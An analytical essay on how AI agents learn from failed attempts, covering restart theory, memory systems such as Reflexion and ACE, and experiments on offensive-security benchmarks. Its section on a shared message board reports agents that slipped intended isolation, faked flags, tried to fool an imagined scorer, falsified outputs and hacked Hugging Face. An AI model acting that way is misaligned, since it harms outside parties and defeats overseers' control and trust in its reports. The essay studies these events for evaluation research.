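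Simon illustrates saved progress with two watchmakers who each build watches of 1,000 parts. Whenever the phone rings, Tempus has to put down his unfinished watch, and it falls apart. Hora builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, so he loses only the one he is working on when he is interrupted. With a 1% chance of interruption at each part, Simon estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. This estimate leaves out most of the time Hora spends on subassemblies he completes without interruption. Including that time still leaves a ratio of about 2,000.

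#### Getting steadily better

An agent may also improve by, for instance, gradually learning how a system behaves, without ruling out options or finishing stages. Suppose *p*ₜ starts at 1% and rises by a fifth after every failure, to 1.2% on the second attempt and 1.44% on the third. By the twentieth attempt it is 32%, and cumulative success is 87%, compared with 18% for twenty independent attempts that each have a 1% chance of success.

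Almost all of that gap appears in the later attempts. The two figures are 7% and 5% after five attempts, and 23% and 10% after ten. An experiment that stopped after five would need many tasks to detect the difference.

The forecast depends heavily on how long the improvement lasts. If the agent stops improving after its fifth attempt and *p*ₜ stays at 2.1%, cumulative success after 20 attempts is 32% instead of 87%. The improvement can't continue at this pace indefinitely, because *p*ₜ would pass 100% on the 27th attempt.

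*EdgeBench* offers a model in which progress speeds up and then slows down. It treats a task as a network of small parts, each worth some score, in which every part the agent has completed makes connected parts easier. If *x* is the completed share of the attainable score and *t* is the time spent, the model reduces to:

d*x* / d(log *t*) = *βx*(1 − *x*)

Here *β* sets the speed. Progress is slow at first because few completed parts can help, and slow at the end because few parts are left. Plotted against the logarithm of time, progress follows an S-shaped curve that fits the average over all 134 tasks very closely. Progress on individual tasks is much less smooth, with long plateaus and sudden jumps. The fit is weak evidence for this mechanism because other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, with typical errors of 0.398 to 0.404 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.390 for this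 model. The model describes scores on tasks that allow partial credit. On a task that an agent either solves or doesn't, the same gradual progress might not show in the score until the attempt that succeeds.

### When the lesson is wrong

In every model so far, what the agent carries over from a failure has been true. Suppose instead that an agent with a 10% chance of success per attempt records the wrong cause for its first failure. It then avoids the approach that works, and its chance falls to 2% on every later attempt. Its cumulative chance of success after ten attempts is 1 − 0.9 × 0.98^9, or 25%, compared with 65% for an agent that remembers nothing.

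Bai and colleagues describe a case of this kind on a simulated shopping site. After a failed first attempt, the agent that kept its account of the failure failed all five remaining attempts. The agent without memory started from the same failure, but it looked at a different product on its second attempt and succeeded.

An agent is unlikely to draw the wrong lesson every time. Suppose half of its lessons are good and raise its chance of success per attempt from 10% to 20%, while the other half are bad and lower it to 2%. Its average chance on the second attempt is then 11%, slightly better than the 10% it would have without memory. Its cumulative chance of success stays ahead of a memory-free agent's through the fourth attempt, but after ten attempts it is 56%, compared with 65% for the memory-free agent. A good lesson speeds up successes that would mostly have come anyway, but a bad one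 keeps the chance of success low for as long as the agent follows it. An experiment with two or three attempts per task could therefore find that memory helps, and one with ten could find that it hurts, with the same agent and the same lessons.

Selection complicates the measurement here too, even on a single task, because series with good notes tend to succeed early and drop out, leaving mostly series with bad notes. In this example *p*ₜ falls from 11% on the second attempt to 5% on the tenth, even though within any one series the agent's chance does not change after the second attempt.

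The operator can undo part of the damage by deleting the wrong note, even without knowing which part of it is wrong. If the agent fails three more times before the note is deleted, six fresh attempts remain out of the original ten, and cumulative success is 55% instead of 25%.

### Why starting over can beat carrying on

Computer scientists encountered this problem long before language models, in programs that make some random choices as they search for solutions. On the same input, such a program may find an answer in a second on one run and still be searching a day later on another.

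Suppose half of an agent's sessions start with an approach that has a 10% chance of success in each hour, and the other half start with one that can't work. A single 20-hour session succeeds 44% of the time. If the agent instead runs four five-hour sessions, each started from scratch, at least one succeeds 60% of the time. With 20 one-hour sessions, the figure is 64%.

The low success rate of long sessions is also a selection effect, because sessions that start with a good approach tend to succeed early and drop out. A session has a 5% chance of success in its first hour. After ten hours without success, it has probably started badly, and its chance in the next hour is down to 2.6%. Restarting brings the chance back to 5% because the new session draws a new starting approach. Restarting doesn't help when the task itself is hard, because the difficulty stays the same.

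The example leaves out the time it takes to restart. If every session starts with an hour of preparation, the one-hour sessions never succeed. Four five-hour sessions then reach 53% and the single long session reaches 43%, so the best length is between the extremes.

Gomes, Selman and Kautz, in *Boosting Combinatorial Search Through Randomization*, traced the unpredictable running times of search programs to "heavy-tailed" distributions, in which extremely long runs are much more common than under a normal distribution. In a later, larger study, *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000) ran search programs thousands of times on the same problem and counted backtracks, the points where a program reaches a contradiction and must undo a choice. On one puzzle, half of the runs needed at most one backtrack, but 0.5% were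 still unfinished after 100,000.

Their explanation is that a few choices largely determine the rest. In a timetable, for example, the remaining tasks are often easy to schedule once the critical ones have a slot. A program that gets those choices right at the start finishes quickly, but one that makes a bad choice early may try an enormous number of arrangements of the details, none of which can succeed until it changes that choice.

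On another puzzle, a program with a total budget of 300 backtracks failed about 70% of the time when it made one continuous run. When it started over after every four backtracks, it failed about 0.01% of the time. For a problem of moving packages by truck and plane, Gomes and colleagues tried a range of limits:

| Backtracks allowed per run | Runs that succeeded | Average backtracks to reach a solution |
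|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.003% | 147,816 |
| 8 | 0.16% | 5,509 |
| 16 | 0.9% | 1,861 |
| 250 | 1.8% | 13,456 |
| 128,000 | 32% | 307,550 |

The best policy succeeded in fewer than 1% of runs. The longest limit had the highest success rate per run, but took about 165 times as much work as the best policy to reach a solution. A per-attempt success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the attempt's budget, and a very effective search method may have a low rate.

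Restarts helped less on a block-stacking problem, where they cut the average time only from 30 minutes to 23, and Gomes and colleagues found no sign of a heavy tail. Restarts help when the chance of finishing soon falls as a run gets longer. If that chance stays constant, a restart that takes no time makes no difference, and if it rises, restarting wastes the progress already made. Wörz and Lorenz later proved that restarts are useful for search algorithms with long-tailed running times, where the longer a run has lasted, the more likely it is to last much longer.

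Gomes and colleagues report that Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman showed in 1993 that if the distribution of running times is fully known, the best plan is to stop every run after the same fixed time and restart. For unknown distributions, Luby and colleagues proposed a schedule that works for any problem. Its run lengths are powers of two, and every two runs of one length are followed by a run of twice that length: 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, and so on. Most runs are short, but the schedule includes increasingly long ones in case the problem needs them.

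*Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025), which applies the idea to planning robots' movements, restates the guarantee. If the best possible restart plan takes an average time of *L*, the schedule takes at most a constant multiple of *L* log *L*, and no method that starts without knowing the distribution can guarantee a better rate in the worst case. Gomes and colleagues found that in practice the schedule often took too long to reach useful run lengths, and they got better results by testing limits on the problem at hand. One limit may not suit a whole batch of tasks. In *Restart Schedules for Ensembles of Problem Instances*, Streeter, Golovin and Smith (2007) note that the distribution may differ between problems, and study how to choose a single schedule for a set of them.

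This theory applies to an agent's memory as well as to the length of its sessions. When an agent carries its notes from attempt to attempt, a mistaken belief from the first attempt acts like a bad early choice in a search program. The attempts together then behave like one long run, and deleting the notes serves as the restart. Wei and colleagues saw an agent repeatedly issue the same command within one attempt, which may be a milder example of the same problem.

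But the theory deals with restarts that discard everything, which would be disastrous in some of the models above. Restarting from nothing cuts the five-stage agent's chance of success from 89% to 5%, and it puts the agent at the lock back to searching 10,000 combinations. An operator who can separate the parts of the record can keep some and discard others. A script that demonstrably completes a stage, or a dial setting confirmed to be right, is worth keeping through any number of restarts. The agent's own explanation of why it failed is the part most likely to be wrong and the easiest to discard.

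## How agents carry lessons from one attempt to the next

After a failed attempt in most evaluations, the test software records the result, restores the environment, clears the agent's context and sends the original instructions again. Language models usually handle each query separately outside tests too. Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamic Cheatsheet* that models therefore often work out the same things again and repeat the same mistakes.

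Learning from failure takes more steps than retrying independently. The agent or its scaffold has to record the attempt, recognise that it failed, diagnose why, write down a lesson and retrieve it when the agent needs it. The agent then has to act on the lesson. Everything it learns this way is stored as text or code outside the model.

### Recognising and explaining a failure

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) built an early version of this cycle, *Reflexion*, and researchers still compare newer methods with it. It has three components, each of which can be a language model with its own instructions. An actor attempts the task, and an evaluator judges whether it succeeded. If not, a self-reflection model reads the transcript and writes a short account of what went wrong and what to do instead. After a reset, the actor tries again with that account in its prompt.

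In one AlfWorld task, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. On its first attempt, it searched the drawers, found a mug on desk 1 and picked it up. There was a lamp on the same desk, but the agent went to desk 2, which had none, and tried twice to switch on a lamp there. In its reflection, the agent concluded that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and noted that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt, it went straight to desk 1, took the mug and turned on the lamp.

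The diagnosis was probably wrong. On both attempts, the agent picked up the mug before using the lamp, so that order can't have caused the first failure. The useful part of the reflection was the lamp's location, a fact from the transcript.

Facts like this can get lost when a system records only part of an attempt. In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) built a memory for agents that browse the web and fix software. They recorded the agent's reasoning instead of what it had seen, because web pages are so long. In the mug task, such a record would have included the agent's false statement that it had found a lamp at desk 2.

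The system also has to detect that an attempt failed. In a capture-the-flag task, failure is obvious because the agent hasn't found the flag. AlfWorld signals when a task is complete but not when an attempt has failed, so Shinn and colleagues used a rule of thumb. The scaffold ended the attempt and prompted the agent to reflect if the agent kept repeating an action and getting the same response, or took more than 30 actions.

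On programming problems, the Reflexion agent wrote up to six tests of its own and ran its code against them. If a correct program fails a faulty test, the agent may still spot the error in the test and leave the program alone, but if a wrong program passes, the agent submits it without trying again. On MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, 16.3% of the programs that passed the agent's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. Reflexion beat plain GPT-4 on HumanEval but not on MBPP.

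Shinn and colleagues also removed steps from the cycle to see which ones mattered, using 50 hard Rust programming problems. GPT-4 alone solved 60% of them. When it reflected and revised its code without running any tests, it solved only 52%. The researchers attribute the drop to harmful edits by an agent that couldn't tell whether its code was already correct. With tests but no written reflections, it solved 60%, and with both it solved 68%. Each gap is only four problems, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that reflection without usable feedback can be worse than no reflection.

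Dynamic Cheatsheet and ReasoningBank have no access to correct answers, so a model has to judge whether each attempt worked. If the model labels a failure as a success, the wrong approach can enter the memory as a recommended strategy.

Even a reliable verdict that an attempt failed doesn't show which step caused the failure. Researchers in reinforcement learning call this the credit assignment problem, and long attempts make it harder. In AlfWorld, the agent often carried on as if it had picked up an object when it had not, so the cause of the failure came much earlier in the transcript. Reflections fixed almost all of these cases. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the agent's reflections were unhelpful, and Shinn and colleagues stopped the experiment after four attempts because it showed no sign of improvement.

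Comparing several attempts at the same task can make failures easier to diagnose. Ouyang and colleagues ran attempts in parallel and had the model contrast them to find reasoning that held up across attempts. If some attempts succeed and others fail, the differences between them point to possible causes. But an agent making a failure-informed retry has never solved the task, so it has only failures to compare.

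### Writing the lesson down

Reflexion's memory is a short list of reflections. To save space in the prompt, Shinn and colleagues kept only the last three in AlfWorld and only the last one on programming problems. By the fifth AlfWorld attempt, the agent no longer sees its reflection on the first, so it may repeat the mistake described there.

Dynamic Cheatsheet instead keeps one running document of strategies, worked solutions and code. If *M*ᵢ is the document when problem *x*ᵢ arrives, and *y*ᵢ is the model's answer, the basic version works in two steps:

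*y*ᵢ = Gen(*x*ᵢ, *M*ᵢ)

*M*ᵢ₊₁ = Cur(*M*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)

The generator reads the document and answers the problem. The curator, which can be the same model with different instructions, then rewrites the document, and anything it leaves out is lost. Suzgun and colleagues found cases where the model wrote that earlier content was "preserved" instead of copying it.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (*Agentic Context Engineering*, 2025) describe a more drastic loss, which they call context collapse. They ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps. At one point the document contained 18,282 tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the document to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no memory. This is a single case, but any method that has a model rewrite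 its whole memory runs the same risk.

Their own method, ACE, keeps a "playbook" of separate entries. Each entry has an identifier, a piece of advice, and counters for how often the agent has marked it helpful or harmful. One model extracts lessons from attempts and another turns them into new entries. Ordinary software then merges these into the playbook, so adding a lesson doesn't risk damaging the others. The design also includes a step that removes near-duplicates, but *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) found that the published ACE code added entries without effective pruning. That paper therefore capped the playbook at 100 entries during training.

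ReasoningBank also adds new items without revising old ones. Each item has a title, a one-sentence description and a longer explanation. The items include strategies from successful attempts and warnings from failed ones. Adding items without deleting any avoids context collapse, but false lessons stay in memory too.

Unlike Reflexion, these three methods carry lessons across a series of different tasks, so Bai and colleagues had to adapt two of them, Dynamic Cheatsheet and ACE, for retries of the same task.

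Memory can also hold working code. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Under Dynamic Cheatsheet, GPT-4o wrote a program that tried all the combinations, saved it and reused it on later puzzles, and its accuracy rose from 10% to 99%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same kind of memory but kept doing the arithmetic by hand and barely improved. An advantage of saving a program rather than written advice is that the agent can run it to see whether it still works.

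Maintaining a memory takes tokens that could otherwise go to more attempts. On one set of competition mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 370 tokens with plain prompting and 1,831 with the running cheat sheet. If two agents get the same number of attempts, the one with memory can therefore use about five times as much computation.

### Finding the lesson and acting on it

If the memory is small, the scaffold can put all of it in the prompt. If it is larger, the scaffold has to search it. ReasoningBank and one version of Dynamic Cheatsheet turn texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then pick the stored items closest to the new task. Because the search relies on similarity, it can return an irrelevant lesson or miss a relevant one from a task that looked different. Suzgun and colleagues report that poorly matched examples sometimes lowered GPT-4o's scores on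 science questions.

The agent may also ignore a lesson it has been given, or follow an old note too literally. A reset can change details such as the values shown on a screen, so Bai and colleagues require the agent to read those values again on each attempt.

False lessons about what doesn't work are particularly hard to correct. If an agent wrongly records that an approach fails, it stops trying that approach and never gets the evidence that would refute the note. In Reflexion, the self-reflection model also receives the earlier reflections, so it can base new explanations on the old mistake.

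Bai and colleagues designed VEX², a scheduler that makes an agent less dependent on a single explanation for a failure. After each failure, a language model lists several possible approaches and divides the remaining attempts among them. In one shopping task, the agent selected the requested shade of foundation, but the purchase still failed. With five attempts left, the scheduler allotted three to a different product, two to rechecking the options on the first product, and none to repeating the same purchase. The scheduler kept the shade because the transcript showed that the agent had selected it correctly, and the agent succeeded on its next attempt.

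Ordinary users can get some of this cycle without a research scaffold. Between sessions, Claude Code keeps the user's instructions and notes on their corrections and preferences, but it doesn't keep a systematic record of failures in either. A user who explains what went wrong supplies the diagnosis along with the correction, but if a session fails while nobody is watching, there is no correction to note. Anthropic's managed agents store event logs, but this is only the first step of the cycle, because something still has to read the logs and extract a lesson.

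A coding agent's changes to files also stay on the disk unless someone undoes them. Telling the agent to try again in the same folder is therefore not the clean retry that most evaluations measure, even if the agent's notes are empty.

### A memory shared between separate agents

Agents can also pass lessons to one another without a designed memory system, as long as one agent can write somewhere that another can read. In OpenAI's tests in July 2026, for example, agents working on security tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but roughly 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

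Much of what the public knows about the board comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent research organisation that studies AI agents. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and analysed the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. About 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent, and the others ran GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the material and found that these agents were often unreliable, so the details are less certain than the main events.

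The July board followed an earlier one. According to SC Media's (2026) report on a talk by two OpenAI employees, agents stuck on their tasks began leaving files for one another in early May, in an internal store of software packages that they all used. Some of the tasks were impossible by accident, including one for which the testers had forgotten to upload a file.

On July 4, heavy traffic from agents caused an outage in the store, and OpenAI began a security investigation. On July 6 it switched to a fresh copy of the store, which it says erased the messages. It restarted testing on July 7 with tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for several days. By the following afternoon, some of them were exchanging messages through the new copy.

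The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to obtain a flag by using one specified flaw in a program. Its creators estimate that this is impossible for 30–40% of the target programs. Late on July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible started the main board by asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

About ten hours after the board began, another agent with the same task appeared. It had a much larger budget left and asked the first agent for its notes. The first agent posted a file of its findings, and the new agent concluded from them that it did not need to repeat a check the first had already made. This was a failure-informed retry that relied on another agent's record.

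The agents also passed on a false belief. Within hours they had found a way to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But after reading the paper on ExploitGym, they concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained this way. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so according to METR the agents could have achieved perfect scores by submitting their flags. Hundreds of them spent days on ways to fool the imagined scorer. An agent could not easily test the belief, because its run ended when it submitted.

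Some agents volunteered for experiments that could make their own tasks unsolvable, to get information for the others. Other agents sought out those with little budget left and pressed them to take part. Several participants crashed or ended their own runs while sending useful findings to the board. In a table of results, each of these runs would count as an ordinary failure, even if it improved the chances of hundreds of other agents.

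The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the search for clues about the scorer. It escalated on July 11, and over 90% of the agents then active on the board joined it. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

It is unclear how much the shared memory helped. METR judges that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even in a very long run. But the investigators never saw the agents achieve their main goal of fooling the scorer, and they could not tell how much of the coordination was a distraction. Because so many runs ended abruptly, there is also no success rate to compare with that of isolated agents.

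### Independence has to be checked

The newcomer that asked for notes was not making a fresh attempt at the task, although it ran in a separate container (a sealed-off environment) and would look like a second fresh attempt in a list of runs. Container resets did not ensure independence either. When a reset returned an agent's memory to an earlier state, the agent's messages stayed on the board, where it could read what it had forgotten.

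Shared information can distort the results in either direction, because a correct finding can raise the success rate of every agent that reads it and a false belief can make them all fail. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of success unless it forms a certain false belief, which makes success impossible. If each agent has a 50% chance of forming that belief on its own, the average success rate per attempt, *p*, is 5%, and 20 independent attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success. If the first agent instead passes whatever it believes to the other 19, so that either all of them hold the false belief or none do, *p* is still 5%, but the chance of at least one success falls to 44%.

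OpenAI intended to isolate the agents but did not notice when the isolation failed. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company was not aware of the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. To check that agents are independent, a tester has to inspect every service that more than one agent can write to, including background infrastructure such as a package store, and search the transcripts for signs of communication.

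Wiping the store on July 6 removed the messages, but agents could still write new ones. Monitoring a single channel would also have been insufficient, because some agents exchanged files through outside services. The transcripts are an imperfect record too, since at least 96 of them contained command outputs that agents had deliberately falsified, though all the cases the investigators found were small tests. METR notes that improvised boards have also appeared in incidents involving agents from companies other than OpenAI.

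Success rates offer another way to check whether attempts on a task are independent. If they are, the rate should not depend on how many other agents are running or have already finished. A tester can run some agents alone, with no shared services, and compare their success rate with that of agents running together. A clear difference would suggest that something is passing between the agents that ran together. Similar rates would be weaker evidence of independence, since the effects of helpful findings and false beliefs could cancel out. If no agent in either group solves the task, the comparison is uninformative, and the tester has to rely on inspecting the environment and the transcripts.

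## Experiments on security tasks

Security tasks suit experiments on retries because it is usually easy to tell whether an attempt succeeded. In *The “Bubble” of Risk*, a blog post about the experiments by Wei and colleagues, Wei calls success unambiguous because an attacker either got into the system or didn't. Software repairs are harder to judge because, as Fan and colleagues point out, a repair can pass every test and still break something the tests don't cover.

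Many security targets are also easy to copy and reset. If a challenge runs in a container, a tester can delete the container after a failure and start an identical one. An attacker can do the same with any program they have a copy of. Attackers have a reason to pay for many attempts, because ransomware alone brings in over $1 billion a year, according to Wei.

The original grader for CVE-Bench, a benchmark of real flaws in web applications, counted some attempts as successes if a certain command appeared in a log, even if the command had not run. Fan and colleagues cite an audit which estimated that the best agent's score on a single attempt was about 29% with the faulty check and 7% with a corrected one. Over five attempts, the scores were about 57.5% and 12.5%. The gap widened because each attempt was another chance of a false success.

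Fan and colleagues repaired two more faults themselves. One grader recorded a web application's initial state before the application had finished setting up, so it could count the application's own changes as a successful attack. In a capture-the-flag challenge, repeated connections left processes running that could eventually exhaust the container's memory, so a late attempt could fail for a reason unrelated to the agent.

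### Rewriting the prompt after each failure

In a 2025 paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Wei and colleagues measured how much an attacker could improve an agent with a small computing budget and no outside help. Their agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an openly available coding model. The tasks came from InterCode CTF, a set of 100 challenges from a competition for high school students. Wei and colleagues removed ten that the agent could not have solved, for example because a server had shut down. They used 54 of the rest for practice and 36 for the test. Each attempt could last up to 20 rounds of interaction. The budget was eight hours on one H100, an AI processor, which cost less than $36.

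The note that the model added to the task prompt after each failure had a fixed form: an explanation of up to 100 words, one thing to stop doing, and one to three things to try. The model was instructed to merge useful earlier advice into the new version instead of discarding it.

Wei and colleagues report that the agent's performance improved by more than 40% within the budget, and that rewriting the prompt was the most effective of the methods they tried. The baseline for that figure is a single attempt, which solved 58% of the tasks. The gain is relative, so 40% amounts to about 23 percentage points. But an agent that simply tries again, with no notes, also improves on a single attempt. The study's counts of unsolved tasks show by how much:

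| Attempts | Solved with independent attempts | Solved with rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.1% | 55.0% |
| 2 | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| 5 | 75.4% | 77.8% |
| 10 | 80.6% | 81.4% |

Ten independent attempts improve on the 58% baseline by 39%, and ten attempts with rewritten prompts improve on it by 40%. Nearly all of the gain at ten attempts therefore comes from the extra attempts.

The three-point gap in the first row gives an idea of how much chance matters, since neither version of the agent has notes on its first attempt. That gap is larger than any later one. Still, the agent with notes started behind and finished ahead. On its second attempt, it solved 31% of the tasks it had failed, compared with 24% for the agent without notes. Selection probably explains some of that difference, since the agent with notes had more tasks left to solve. The results are consistent with a small benefit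 from the notes that peaks around the fifth attempt, but 36 tasks are too few to be sure.

Rewriting also uses computing power, so the budget covered up to 33 independent attempts but at most 15 with rewritten prompts. By the tenth attempt, the agent without notes was still solving about 0.3 more tasks with each attempt, so an eleventh would bring it about level with the agent with notes after ten. To stay ahead at the full budget, the agent with notes would have to gain almost as much from its last five attempts as the agent without notes gained from its last 23. Wei and colleagues report that rewriting came out ahead at this budget, but they show the comparison only in charts and don't print a numerical score for independent attempts.

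Wei and colleagues also sorted the failures by cause. The average number of tasks lost because the agent's output didn't follow the required format fell from 2.9 on the first attempt to 0.2 after ten attempts with rewritten prompts, and from 2.4 to 0.1 with independent attempts. They attribute the first drop to the rewriting, but a formatting mistake may not happen again on the next try anyway. Rewriting might be more useful when the agent keeps giving the same response until its time runs out. The average number of tasks lost this way fell from 0.9 to 0.6 with rewritten prompts and from 0.9 to 0.8 without, though a difference of 0.2 tasks is weak evidence.

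The InterCode test tasks were fairly easy, as the agent solved more than half of them on its first attempt. On a typical run, it failed about 37 of 40 tasks on one harder benchmark and about 194 of 200 on another. Wei and colleagues report results for rewritten prompts only on the InterCode tasks. A record of failures might matter more on tasks that fresh attempts almost never solve, but their experiment didn't test this.

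### Revising the whole scaffold

Fan and colleagues tested more extensive changes on harder tasks. Their system, CyberEvolver, revises an agent's scaffold for one target at a time. After a failed run, a model condenses the transcript but keeps the agent's actions word for word. It lists the agent's weaknesses, explains the likely cause of each, and scores the run's progress from 0 to 100. A model then edits up to four parts of the scaffold: the general strategy, the rules for using the environment, how the agent sees command output, and a library of how-to guides.

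CyberEvolver tries several revisions at once. It selects the failed versions with the highest progress scores, makes three variants of each and runs them, up to a maximum of 16 runs per target. As a memory-free control, Fan and colleagues ran the unchanged starting agent 16 times on each target.

The experiments used three benchmarks. NYU CTF has 192 challenges from a university-level competition, AutoPenBench has 33 practice systems for the agent to break into, and a corrected version of CVE-Bench has 40 web applications. Each of four models attempted all three benchmarks, with CVE-Bench run both with and without a description of the flaw, which gave 16 settings.

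Independent attempts soon stopped adding much. Going from 4 to 16 attempts raised the success rate by only 1.4 percentage points on average. CyberEvolver beat the 16 independent attempts in every setting, by an average of 13.6 points. The results for one of the models, Kimi-K2.5, also include a simpler method that keeps a text playbook for each target:

| Benchmark | One attempt | 16 independent attempts | Playbook, 16 attempts | CyberEvolver, up to 16 attempts |
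|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYU CTF | 30.4% | 39.6% | 43.2% | 54.7% |
| AutoPenBench | 52.5% | 60.6% | 54.5% | 72.7% |
| CVE-Bench, no description | 18.3% | 20.0% | 27.5% | 37.5% |

CyberEvolver's lead over independent attempts ranged from 5 to 39 points. The two largest leads were both on AutoPenBench, where each task is worth 3 points. Without those two settings, the average lead would be about 11 points, still far more than Wei and colleagues found.

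In one competition challenge, which only 4.1% of 1,096 human teams had solved, the starting agent used its whole budget on an approach that couldn't work. A revised version of the agent found the actual weakness and solved the challenge in 18 steps. The 16 independent attempts all used the same strategy instructions, so nothing in the scaffold steered the agent away from an unworkable approach.

CyberEvolver also used 17.5% fewer tokens in total than the 16 independent attempts. Part of this saving comes from its success, because both versions stopped working on a target once they solved it. Fan and colleagues describe the total as a sum over the 16 runs, so it may leave out the model calls that diagnose failures and rewrite the scaffold.

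The size of the advantage probably depends on how hard the tasks are for the model. Fan and colleagues cite a 90% single-attempt score that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.3-Codex on 34 of the 40 CVE-Bench tasks. That test used the first version of the benchmark, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But a model that solves most targets on its first attempt can gain little from retries of any kind, though it might gain more on harder targets.

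### Lessons about the target or a better agent

Comparing CyberEvolver with independent attempts is fair for an attacker choosing between the two methods, but it is a poor test of the effect of memory because CyberEvolver's agents also differ from the starting agent in other ways. Fan and colleagues deliberately made the starting scaffold minimal, so a model revising it may add general advice that would help on any target, even if a particular failure prompted the revision.

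Wei and colleagues saw an improvement of this general kind in a separate experiment, where they had their model redesign the agent's workflow based on its results on the 54 practice tasks. One of the new workflows reduced the average number of failures on the 36 test tasks from 16.2 to 13.2. The redesign did not draw on failures from the test tasks, so the agent could not have learned anything specific about them.

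Human-designed scaffolds give a rough idea of how much a better design could contribute. With Kimi-K2.5 on CVE-Bench without descriptions, a human-designed system of several cooperating agents solved 35.0% of the tasks within four attempts. CyberEvolver solved 37.5%, and the starting agent solved 20.0% in 16 attempts. In this setting, a better scaffold could account for almost all of CyberEvolver's lead over the starting agent without any lessons about the target.

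But this was an extreme case. Fan and colleagues tested two human-designed systems on each benchmark. Across all 16 settings, the better of the two did about as well in four attempts as the starting agent did in 16. On AutoPenBench, it did worse than the starting agent with three of the four models. The starting agent was therefore not unusually weak, so general improvement is less likely to explain the whole 13.6 points. The comparison doesn't settle the matter, because a scaffold that a model revises for itself could still suit that model better than one designed by people.

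CyberEvolver's search over several variants is another possible cause. The 16 independent attempts all use the same instructions, while CyberEvolver's runs use many different ones. Fan and colleagues found that variants made from the same parent were rarely near-duplicates. Different instructions can lead an agent to different approaches, and some will solve targets that others miss, just as several different agents together solve more tasks than one. This variety would help even if none of the instructions drew on an earlier failure.

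Fan and colleagues also tried HGM, a method from software engineering that revises an agent's code and keeps the versions that do best. They gave it 640 evaluations on the 40 CVE-Bench targets without descriptions, an average of 16 per target. With Kimi-K2.5, its versions together solved 25.0% of the targets, compared with 20.0% for independent attempts and 37.5% for CyberEvolver. Searching over versions of an agent was therefore not enough by itself to match CyberEvolver, though 72% of HGM's variants only added wrappers around tools, so this was not a strong test of what a more varied search could do.

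### A playbook for each target

The playbook method comes closer to testing memory alone, because it does not search over several variants or rewrite the rest of the scaffold. Fan and colleagues adapted ACE, which stores lessons as text entries, to keep a separate playbook for each target over 16 attempts.

With Kimi-K2.5, the playbook agent solved seven more NYU CTF challenges than the independent attempts did, and three more CVE-Bench tasks without descriptions, but two fewer AutoPenBench tasks. CVE-Bench and AutoPenBench are so small that differences of two or three tasks could easily be due to chance.

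On NYU CTF, the playbook agent was ahead with all four models, by 7, 7, 16 and 25 challenges out of 192. On CVE-Bench without descriptions, it was also ahead with all four, but by no more than three tasks. When the agent received a description of the flaw, the playbook made almost no difference. Failed attempts may therefore mainly help the agent find out what the flaw is, but the numbers are too small to establish that.

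Across the 16 settings, the playbook agent did better than the independent attempts in ten, tied in three and did worse in three. Its average lead was 3.8 points, compared with CyberEvolver's 13.6. It also used about 36% fewer tokens than the independent attempts, so comparing them at equal numbers of attempts may understate the benefit of the notes for a given number of tokens.

The playbook agent matched most of CyberEvolver's gain with DeepSeek-V3.1 but much less of it with Kimi-K2.5. On NYU CTF, CyberEvolver solved 29 more challenges than independent attempts did with each model. The playbook agent solved 25 more with DeepSeek but only seven more with Kimi. Written notes may have been enough for most of the gain with DeepSeek, while most of the gain with Kimi seems to have needed something else in CyberEvolver, such as the search or the more extensive revisions.

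Fan and colleagues also tested ACE with one playbook that carried lessons from target to target. With four attempts, this version averaged about two points below four independent attempts. Lessons from other targets did not help overall, which fits the team's view that security targets vary too much for shared advice to work well. But the version with separate playbooks had 16 attempts per target, so the difference between the two versions isn't due only to where the lessons came from.

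Some of the gains and losses in both ACE results may come from the agent's tools instead of its notes. The ACE agent used different tools from the starting agent, and Fan and colleagues did not report 16 attempts by the ACE agent with an empty playbook.

### Controls that would separate the causes

The cause of CyberEvolver's gain affects how testers can measure it. If CyberEvolver mainly produces a better general scaffold, testers can measure that scaffold's success rate on fresh attempts. If the gain comes from lessons about one target, it won't show up in fresh attempts.

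Fan and colleagues describe two simplified versions of CyberEvolver for comparison. One revises the whole scaffold in a single step, and the other replaces the structured diagnosis with a plain timeline of the run. The model still reads about the failed attempt in both versions, so neither is a memory-free control.

A better experiment would keep the starting agent, the number of attempts and the token budget the same. It would then vary what the model reads before revising the scaffold:

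| What the model reads | What a gain over the row above would suggest |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and the scaffold stays the same | Baseline |
| Only that the attempt failed | Revision and variety help without a detailed record |
| A failed run on another target of the same type | Failures teach general lessons |
| The failed run on the current target | The agent uses lessons about this target |

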